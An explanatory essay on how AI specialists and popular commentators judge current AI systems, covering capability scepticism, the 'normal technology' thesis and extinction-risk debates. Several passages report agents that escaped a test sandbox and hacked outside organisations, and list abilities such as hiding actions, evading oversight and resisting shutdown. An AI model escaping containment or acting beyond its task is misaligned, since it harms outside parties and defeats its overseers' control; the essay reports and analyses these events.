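# How AI specialists judge current AI systems, and why popular commentary says something different

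## What the specialists disagree about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things for which people need intelligence. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, most public argument about AI has concerned large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. The people who build, study and test these systems disagree widely about them. Some think the technology has limited potential, others expect it to spread through society slowly, much as electricity did, and others think it may kill everyone within ten years. Journalists and commentators pass these judgements on to a far larger audience, but their versions do not always match what any specialist believes.

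In March 2025, the disagreement seemed to be between companies and universities. In *Startups and academics clash*, Barfield (2025) reported for the news agency AFP that company leaders were saying artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work, was near. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said it was "coming into view". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of its rival Anthropic, thought it could come as early as 2026. Many academics considered these claims marketing. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt said that businesses had made big investments "and they have to pay off". He parodied their warnings as a sales pitch that their product is so dangerous that only they can be trusted with it.

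Eighteen months later, researchers inside the companies raised the alarm. Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026 and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Two people still at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). One of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026) was an AFP story. Other specialists were not persuaded. In ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026), Hank Hoffmann, chair of computer science at the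 University of Chicago, called the cinematic version of the danger "very much overblown".

The two episodes concern different claims, so they do not show the companies changing sides from optimism to fear. In 2025 the academics were disputing that very powerful AI was near, and in 2026 Hoffmann was disputing that AI threatens humanity. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. The accusation of marketing continued after the subject changed, and *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) repeated it in October. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who thinks the warnings are wrong, does not think they help sell anything. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

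### The systems in question

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to guess what comes next in a text. Developers show the model text from books, websites and code, compare its guess with the real continuation, and adjust the parameters to make the real continuation slightly more probable. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers then train it further by rewarding answers that follow instructions or that solve problems with checkable solutions, such as writing code that has to pass tests.

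Much of the argument about limits concerns scaling, which means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters. Specialists raise at least two different objections to it. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told AFP in early 2025 that "just scaling up" language models would not bring them to human level. In ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), Sauvik Das, who works on AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed to shortages of chips, data centres and high-quality data, and doubted whether the leading companies have what they need for a dramatically better model. New data centres would address Das's objection but not LeCun's, which is to the method itself.

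An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and tools such as a browser and a code editor. The model writes out an action, the program performs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. Agents have made the dispute about danger more concrete because an agent that goes wrong can take harmful actions, not just produce bad text as a chatbot would. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) defines an agent that "goes rogue" as one that takes action beyond the task people gave it.

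Researchers compare models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A good score shows that a model can do those tasks, but specialists disagree about how much more it shows.

AGI is the least settled of these terms, so two researchers can give very different dates for it even if they agree on the facts. Veiga uses it for AI that does at least as well as people on a wide variety of intellectual work, and adds that the definition is loose. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, needed a firmer definition for a questionnaire and chose AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A system could meet Field's definition and still fail at many things an ordinary office worker does every day, while a system that only matched that worker at everything would not meet it.

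As of December 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the major AI companies, produce new mathematics, and can break into computer networks without a person directing each step. The claim about code comes from *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026 by Amodei, who sells such models. It says that only four years earlier, models could barely write a coherent line. Nolan reports that OpenAI briefed the press in September about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. The break-ins happened during tests. In one, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents got out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In others, according to Veiga, three Anthropic models hacked into three outside organisations. People had removed some safeguards beforehand to see how far the models would go. Veiga also cites the 2026 International AI Safety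 Report, which drew on more than 100 independent experts and found early signs of abilities relevant to escaping human control, though not at levels that would make escape possible. The report came out early in the year, before the summer's break-ins.

### Three questions that run together

A specialist who says that AI is overhyped or underrated may be talking about what current systems can do, how fast they will change society, or how dangerous they are. Many arguments shift between these subjects without anyone noticing. Dan Linna of Northwestern University told ABC7 Chicago that most experts think "we're many breakthroughs away" from an AGI that really threatens humanity. This is a conclusion about danger drawn from a premise about capability, and it holds only for dangers that require AGI. In the same report, Hoffmann named two that don't: today's tools give malicious people a greater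 ability to attack power grids and financial networks, and AI may produce software faster than people can verify it. Das makes a similar distinction. He sees no plausible path by which a model improves itself out of human control, but he thinks there is "a real risk" that AI drastically lowers the barrier for people who want to do large-scale harm, for instance with a biological weapon.

How fast AI changes society is also a separate question from how capable it is. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not belittle AI. They use it to reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species. Readers misunderstood them often enough that they had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that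 "normal" means neither mundane nor predictable. In one of the guide's headings, they suggest that people who warmed to the thesis because OpenAI's model GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it. Those readers had mistaken a view about how AI will fit into society for a view about how good the models are.

Apart from speed, specialists disagree about capability and danger. Views on these two questions combine in four ways, and at least one specialist holds each combination. "Limited" here means well short of human-level general intelligence. "Harmless" means that the specialist expects ordinary care to prevent any severe harm, though some things may still go wrong.

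LeCun holds that the systems are limited and harmless. He told Forlini in October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about the hacking incidents, which he blames on leaky, badly designed sandboxes and considers entirely preventable. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of language models, agrees with LeCun about extinction but about little else concerning harm. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) denies that today's machines are superintelligent (far beyond human ability) or are trying to take over, but says AI is already doing damage. The following month he predicted that it would cost lives (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). These views are consistent, because a system can do harm when someone trusts it despite its unreliability, or when it is just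 good enough to help a criminal.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes AI as both capable and harmful. It predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and it lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks. The danger follows from the capability, since much of the knowledge needed to cure a disease could also be used to cause one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that disaster is not inevitable because the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments. An earlier Amodei essay, reported on by Semafor in January 2026, warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks.

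It is hard to find a specialist who holds, without qualification, that AI is both capable and harmless. The clearest proponent of this view is a commentator, Messer (2026), who says in *The death of humanity* that humanity's death is not coming, but "the most magical age in human history" is. The view makes some sense, because a system's ability does not determine what people will use it for or how much access they will give it. Among specialists, Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to this view. They accept that AI may transform society and reject the dystopian forecasts, but they do not call it harmless.

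| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Yann LeCun: scaling language models will not reach human level (early 2025); "zero concerns" about rogue agents (October 2026) | Gary Marcus: no superintelligence yet and no extinction, but real damage already (September 2026) |
| Capable | Stephen Messer: a "magical age", no extinction (October 2026). Nearest specialists: Narayanan and Kapoor (April 2025) | Dario Amodei: cures for most major diseases, and serious risks from the same technology (September 2026) |

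### Who counts as a specialist

A specialist here is anyone who builds, studies or evaluates AI systems professionally, which includes a great many people. Field's survey admitted anyone with graduate-level coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience in it, and even within that group, safety researchers answered differently from academics and industry engineers. Readers therefore learn little from the phrase "experts say" unless they know which experts it refers to.

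Academics such as Kersting, Hoffmann and Das do not depend on selling the models, but they mostly work with what the companies have released. Company researchers see unreleased systems and internal test results. They also tend to own shares, which is why it matters that Coxon left two months before his were due to vest, as The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* (2026) reports. Evaluators test models or investigate what went wrong with them. Two such research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the Hugging Face incident. Evaluators are more independent than company staff, but what they can find out depends partly on the access companies give them.

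Executives should be considered separately from the researchers they employ, because they see as much as anyone but have the most to gain from what the public believes. It is less clear whether this leads them to exaggerate or understate. Kersting suspects them of exaggerating. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers instead tone down their language for the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. Executives' public statements are poor evidence on this question, and testimony from staff about what their colleagues believe is better.

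Such testimony has its own limit, as Marcus points out. Coxon can say what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but whether a superintelligent machine could wipe out the human species depends on matters such as war and infrastructure, and working at an AI company doesn't give anyone special knowledge of those. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to AFP in 2025 that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work at the companies developing them. If so, agreement among a thousand company employees is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent people. Agreement among academics is weaker evidence for the same reason, since some of the sceptics at universities will have stayed there because they were sceptical.

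Some people move between categories. LeCun was at Meta in 2025 and had his own company, AMI Labs, by the autumn of 2026. Paul Christiano, who backed the September warning, went from a US government body that evaluates AI to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Press labels also make the categories less clear. ABC7 Chicago presented both Hoffmann and Linna as AI experts, though Linna directs a programme on law and technology. Several outlets called Coxon a safety researcher, but Nolan reports that Coxon worked on how to train models.

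### What popular commentary includes

Popular commentary is what the press, broadcasters, newsletters, podcasts and widely shared posts tell a general audience about AI. Its views range from boosterish to alarmist. Messer is a booster, someone who promises a splendid future and dismisses the dangers. An alarmist example is the headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, which gives a date but no probability.

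Articles published in September 2026 also dismissed the fear that AI will cause human extinction. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, compares this fear to the panic over Covid, and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. People can dismiss extinction without thinking AI is safe. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries instead about people using AI "to oppress, hurt and kill" other people, a position closer to that of Marcus and Das than to LeCun's.

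Some specialists also write for the general public. Marcus has a newsletter, and Amodei publishes long essays. Their judgements there are still specialist judgements, but interviewers' and headline writers' interpretations of them are popular commentary.

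## The view that current systems are limited

LeCun and Marcus both think that today's AI systems lack something essential, but they disagree about what it is. LeCun thinks the systems need a model of the physical world, while Marcus thinks they need the ability to apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. Neither changed his mind in November 2026, when a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Other sceptics are less concerned with how the systems work than with how easily people overrate them.

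### Predicting text and understanding the world

LeCun laid out the argument at length for Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, an interview published no later than June 2026. It has three premises:

1. To act intelligently, a system must be able to predict the consequences of its actions.
2. It can do that only with a model of how the world works.
3. Learning to predict the next word does not produce such a model.

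LeCun concludes that no language model will reach human-level intelligence, whatever its size.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which LeCun supports with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, so about 100 trillion bytes have reached the child's brain through the eyes alone. A large language model trains on nearly the same amount of data, 20 to 30 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word) at about three bytes each. A person would need some 400,000 years to read that much text. According to *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, LeCun was still using the calculation at the end of November to argue that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

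The totals do match, but a byte of vision is hard to compare with a byte of text. Most of what reaches a child's eyes repeats what was there a moment earlier, whereas people wrote the text because they thought it worth recording. Children born blind grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else, though LeCun could answer that they still touch things and move around. A bigger problem is that the conclusion covers only text. The leading companies also train their models on images and sound, and on tasks where the model acts and gets feedback, so LeCun could be wrong about these systems even if he is right about text.

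Researchers have also looked inside models for the world model that LeCun says is missing. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It had never seen a board, yet they could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered this internal representation of the board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Learning to predict a sequence can therefore produce a representation of the process that generates it, at least for a board game, but that representation may be inaccurate. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained a model on directions for taxi rides in New York. It gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that could not exist, and its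 performance fell sharply when it had to take detours.

LeCun's own research has since complicated the third premise. His alternative to next-word prediction is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. If you balance a pen on your hand and let go, you know it will fall but not in which direction, so no system could predict every pixel of the next video frame. A JEPA instead learns an abstract description of the scene that leaves out the unpredictable details, and makes its predictions within that description.

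In October, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) asked in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* when models trained on different media come to represent the world in the same way, for instance by treating the same things as similar. They proved that JEPAs do so, up to a rotation, if each pair of training examples consists of two observations of one scene. Next-word prediction is a poor version of the same method because its pairs are just parts of one document. It aligns language models' representations with those of vision models, but only through scale. With better pairs, training took 42 times fewer samples. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters matched the representations of two standard image models more closely than any language model they tried did, including ones with 72 billion parameters.

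This suggests that language models learn inefficiently, but the small model that beat them also learned from text. If text can produce representations that match vision so well, the amount of data reaching a child's eyes matters less than LeCun's calculation suggests, and the training method matters more. At least for representing scenes, the objection is now closer to saying that language models learn wastefully from text than that they can never learn enough from it. The paper doesn't settle whether a language model can predict the effects of its own actions.

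On that question, LeCun said in Seoul in October that any teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere (IT之家, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He has held this position all year. In April he called the industry's bet on language models "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026), and in July he told a Paris conference that they are useful but no route to real intelligence (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He also has a financial interest in being right. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the funding of his company, AMI Labs, at $1.03 billion, and Gamble's firm is one of his investors. The same article reports that preprints from his own circle show current world models to be brittle. None of this makes his argument wrong, but there is not yet evidence that world models can do better.

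### Unfamiliar problems

Marcus's argument, which is older than language models, is that a system that has learned a rule can apply it to cases unlike those it learned from. Neural networks often can't, so he concludes that they have learned something less than the rule. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Marcus described a small network that learned to copy binary numbers but saw only even ones, which end in 0. A child would have seen at once that the task was to copy. The network copied new even numbers well but failed on odd ones, because no number in its training had a 1 in the last place.

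Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, ran a similar test on language models in 2024. They used puzzles such as "If abcd changes to abce, what does ijkl change to?" Then they shuffled the alphabet, stated the new order, and asked again. People did about as well as before, while GPT-4 and its predecessors did much worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that GPT-4 could solve the shuffled puzzles if it was allowed to run code to count positions in the alphabet, so the failure might have been in counting. Explanations like this are difficult to rule out, and a failure in a 2024 model is weak evidence about a 2026 one.

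In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. His benchmark, ARC, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old ones helps little.

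Language models did badly on ARC for five years, until OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent in December 2024, using an enormous amount of computing power per puzzle. Chollet then accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks, but noted that it still failed some very easy puzzles and denied that it was AGI. He could keep his definition of intelligence, which concerns efficiency, because o3 was extremely inefficient. As with LeCun's "never", the claim that these systems cannot do something became the claim that they need far more resources than a person to do it, which is a real limitation but one that money can overcome.

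### Fluent answers and working products

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that a system that learns from text alone cannot learn meaning, however well it writes. In her view, meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, and text contains only the words.

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, describes an imaginary octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns their habits of conversation well enough to pose as one of them, and small talk goes smoothly. Then the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. The following year, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors expressed the same idea in the now famous term "stochastic parrots", meaning systems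 that stitch words together by probability without reference to meaning.

Bender argues that people are fooled because they automatically imagine a mind behind fluent language. LeCun agrees on this point, telling Gamble that people are biased towards seeing intelligence in anything that expresses itself in language. But this bias explains how people could be mistaken about a model's understanding without showing that they are. The bear example tests the claim more directly, and today's models would give quite sensible advice about a bear, because they learn from the internet, which contains much more than two people's small talk. Bender can reply that good advice still isn't understanding, but then the dispute is about the word "understanding", and settling it would not help much in predicting what the systems will be able to do.

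Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, described a related mistake in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). He observed that a person who can tell you that a photo shows people playing frisbee can also tell you roughly how big a frisbee is and whether you can eat one. Performance on one task is a decent guide to a person's competence at related tasks but not to a machine's, so anyone who sees an impressive demonstration and assumes the machine can do related tasks will overestimate it.

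Even a small error rate matters for agents because errors accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and cannot recover from errors, will correctly finish a 100-step task only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). That may be enough for a demonstration, which needs one success, but not for a business that runs the agent all day and needs nearly every run to succeed. The calculation overstates the problem for agents that notice and correct their mistakes, and a good deal of recent progress has consisted of getting them to do so.

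Brooks's favourite example is driving. Ernst Dickmanns's team had a van driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020. The 33-year gap supports Brooks's point about delay, but gives less support to the view that the product will never arrive. LeCun's car that drives everywhere still doesn't exist, but passengers in several American cities can take a driverless taxi within its service area.

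### What the mathematical proofs refute

Several results within one year count strongly against the claim that language models cannot reason. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, lists them. In May an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI presented its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about how fluids move, in September, and answers to hundreds of other questions in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, explains that Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs the next day.

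*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) is an ironic title, and the irony is fair. If a parrot can only rearrange what people have written, the solutions to hundreds of open problems would have to have been in the training text already. Dana Moshkovitz, who spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, said that the AI proof of it uses a completely new construction (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Another mathematician told the New York Times that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal" (*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, The Straits Times, 2026). Fluency can't explain the results either, because the proof checker Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the rules.

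Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gives several reasons not to generalise from it. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months. The work also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds of people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods that depend on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. He compares the result to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and turned out to be good for little else.

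The point about guidance is fair for the Riemann hypothesis but weak for October's results. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reported that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or made progress on 372 and failed on about nine in ten, but mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems. Deep Blue is also a poor comparison because it could only play chess, whereas the models doing this mathematics belong to the same families that write software and answer medical questions.

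Marcus's point about checking holds up much better. Aaronson notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several results without one were withdrawn. So the models still produce arguments that look right and aren't, and the checker catches them. Where there is a quick, reliable check, as in mathematics and much of programming, a system can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works. Nobody has such a check for a business plan or a diagnosis. The proofs can't show how far the ability carries over to ordinary work, which has to be measured.

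This hardly affects LeCun's position, because he had already made an exception for coding and mathematics. He told Gamble that manipulating symbols is itself the substance of reasoning in those fields, so he expected language models to do well there. His stronger claim in the same interview, that language models cannot search for an answer and just produce one token after another, is harder to defend. He could reply that the combination of model, tools and checker does the searching. But companies sell and deploy that combination, so a limit that applies only to the bare model has little bearing on current systems.

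Some critics object that the proofs give people no insight. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that the product of mathematics is understanding and that theorems are only a part of it. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas. They may all be right about what mathematics is for, but that doesn't affect what the machine can do, and a correct argument that the best human experts can't yet follow seems poor evidence that the machine is limited.

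### Sceptics who see little to fear

On 16 September 2026, a week after Coxon's warning spread, Business Insider published the views of several researchers who thought the worst scenarios were exaggerated. According to IT之家's Chinese summary, *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026), they argued that a plan made on a computer also needs equipment, money, access or people to do physical harm. AI systems don't have these by themselves, so they can design much more than they can carry out.

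The main example was a lethal virus. Anselm Levskaya, a senior research engineer at Google who has built DNA synthesisers and worked on virus engineering, said that after an AI generates a sequence, somebody still has to assemble it in a laboratory and get it to produce virus particles. They then have to test at length whether the virus replicates, spreads and evades the immune system, and nobody can design those properties at a desk. Eric Xing, president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, said more bluntly that a blueprint and a virus are completely different things, and that people who equate them are either lying for attention or ignorant.

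Biologists and biosecurity researchers have made the same case in more depth. In Semafor's 2023 piece *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies bioweapons programmes, stressed that each step in making a bioweapon takes different experts with hands-on skill that no model can replace. The biologist Claus Wilke, quoted by Belshaw in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, says that nobody has done the basic science needed to combine the lethality of one flu strain with the contagiousness of another, and that no AI could work it out without expensive experiments.

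This is a good argument against an AI acting alone, but a weaker one against a trained person with a laboratory and an AI to help. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reports that people have already built AI-designed viruses that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*, though it points out that a virus that attacks bacteria is many steps short of one that attacks people. Almost all the AI leaders interviewed for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) named a pathogen made with AI help as the risk that worries them most. They were thinking of a human attacker, and Axios adds that even this isn't likely.

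The researchers also argue that people start most harmful acts. Jürgen Schmidhuber, scientific director of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, said that many people confuse AI as a tool with an artificial scientist that sets its own goals and runs its own experiments, and that many current risks come from people using the tool. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, thought the debate had moved too far into science fiction. He has held that view for at least three years. Fortune (2023) reported that he called such fears a distraction from "real risks with this technology". Cohere sells AI to businesses, so he has a reason to reassure customers, just as his rivals may have a reason to impress them.

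Schmidhuber's distinction is important for deciding whom to blame and what to regulate, but it doesn't reduce the harm. A fraud victim loses the same money whether a person or a program had the idea. A law professor at the University of Georgia made a similar point in the Business Insider story, saying that someone can doubt that AI will cause human extinction and still expect autonomous AI to make cyberattacks and surveillance worse.

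The argument from physical distance also doesn't cover harm done entirely on computers. LeCun grants that language models are good at code, and breaking into a network is largely a matter of code, so the models' limits can't explain his lack of concern about the summer's break-ins. He is unconcerned because he thinks better sandboxes would have prevented them. He told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do". He also said that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If so, he has reason to be concerned about what those laboratories will let out next.

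The first branch has better support on the question of AI taking control by itself, because the International AI Safety Report's finding supports it. To do so, current systems would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). But the finding covers only present systems and one kind of harm.

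### Sceptics who see harm already

Bender and Gebru share this low opinion of the technology but draw nearly the opposite conclusion from it. They think the danger comes from people using systems that don't work as if they did. The more people overrate a system, the more decisions they hand to it, and the more harm its errors do.

Gebru had evidence of this well before ChatGPT. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Joy Buolamwini tested programs that guessed a person's sex from a photo. The error rate was at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. These programs were not close to general intelligence, but companies were already selling them. A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would not have known which people the program was failing.

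A limited system can still do harm, either because it is unreliable or because it is good at something like hacking or forging images. General intelligence is an average over many abilities, so a system with a low average can still have one dangerous strength or weakness.

Mitchell's most recent comments show how a sceptic can read the summer's events this way. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) reports that she agrees with LeCun about what happened at OpenAI. In her account, the engineers had removed safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and they could have switched it off at any time had they been paying attention. Mitchell faults the company, saying it "did not have proper security measures in place", while LeCun sees nothing to worry about in the same facts. Ball uses her account to argue for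 urgent laws against present dangers such as fraud and deepfakes.

Many who hold this view add that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points to data centres and weapons. Marcus goes further and blames the "Doomers" for making the leading companies richer and more powerful, since investors treat each warning as an advertisement. Whether talk of extinction does reduce attention to existing harms is an empirical question, and the existence of one harm is not evidence against another. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suggest that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and also that AI may kill everyone, and they treat the two claims as compatible.

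The argument from unreliability has its own weakness, because it holds only while the systems stay unreliable. As they improve, errors should cause harm less often on any given task, though people will also trust the systems with bigger tasks. Harm from deliberate misuse should grow, because better tools help criminals as much as anyone else. Marcus's position allows for such improvement. In September he wrote that machines are not superintelligent yet but presumably will be eventually, so his scepticism is a judgement about today's systems. Someone who relied on the parrot argument to dismiss what AI might do in future would find improvement much harder to explain.

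## The view that AI is a powerful but ordinary technology

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting better but argue that it will still take decades to transform the economy. Their position depends much less on model quality than does the view of sceptics such as Marcus, who have to re-examine it each time the models improve.

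Narayanan and Kapoor present "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that today's AI is a tool, and that thinking of it as a humanlike mind doesn't help anyone understand its effects on society. The prediction is that this will stay true for the foreseeable future, and that AI's effects will be large but slow to arrive. They call this prediction their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. It covers a world with far more advanced AI than today's, but they don't claim to know what comes after that. The prescription is that people should stay in control of AI, which they think requires neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough.

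Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about the economy hardly overlap with their arguments about safety, so a reader can accept the economic arguments and reject the ones about safety. They made this point in their September 2025 guide to the essay.

### Four stages, each with its own delays

The economic argument comes from the study of diffusion, or how new technologies spread. In this account, a technology goes through four stages, each slowed by different things. Narayanan gave examples in slides he presented at the World Bank, which were based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

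Invention produces a method, such as the large language model. Methods can improve quickly, but researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas. For decades most of them neglected neural networks, which all of today's leading models use.

Innovation turns the method into a product, such as an editor that writes code, and the main obstacle at this stage is reliability. Suppose an agent scores 70 per cent on a test. It might succeed every time at the same 70 per cent of tasks, so a business can safely use it for those. Or it might fail at random three times in ten on any task, so somebody has to check everything. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) said that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases. The team then measured reliability separately in models released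 over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply over that period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

People then have to adopt the product. They need time to learn what it is good for, and they are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. The essay gives the example of a sepsis prediction tool made by the health software company Epic, which seemed accurate in internal tests but in hospitals missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, explains that slow adoption also holds back invention, because developers need to learn from real use. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took two decades because developers could not safely let them make millions of mistakes on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work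 is more like driving than chess.

The last stage is adaptation, when organisations, laws and customs change to make full use of the technology. It is the hardest to predict because it often requires many people to act together. Their guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to software engineering, where people have adopted AI especially fast and few regulations stand in the way. They call the work a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then test it, fit it into the customer's systems and answer for it. AI speeds up the writing, which Narayanan estimates was originally only about a third of the work. If a project took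 30 days and AI made the coding ten times faster, the ten days of coding would shrink to one and the project would still take 21 days. The engineer would be about 1.4 times as productive, and even instant coding would only raise that to 1.5.

The calculation is right as long as AI speeds up nothing else. Narayanan and Kapoor say that better models alone won't automate the deciding and delivering. This seems too confident, since agents already write tests and explain unfamiliar code, which are both in the part of the job that is supposed to be hard to automate.

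The delays come mostly after invention, so a bad model is not evidence for the thesis. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor complained about the readers who came to accept it after GPT-5. They added that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view either, so by their own standard the Riemann proof doesn't weaken it.

The name has probably added to the confusion. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators, Watters (2026) treated calling AI normal as a rhetorical move. The two authors admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they wanted one that would stand out against talk of superintelligence.

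### The lesson of electric factories

The favourite historical comparison among people who hold this view is with electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor, kept the shafts and belts, and gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and could rearrange the factory to suit the work.

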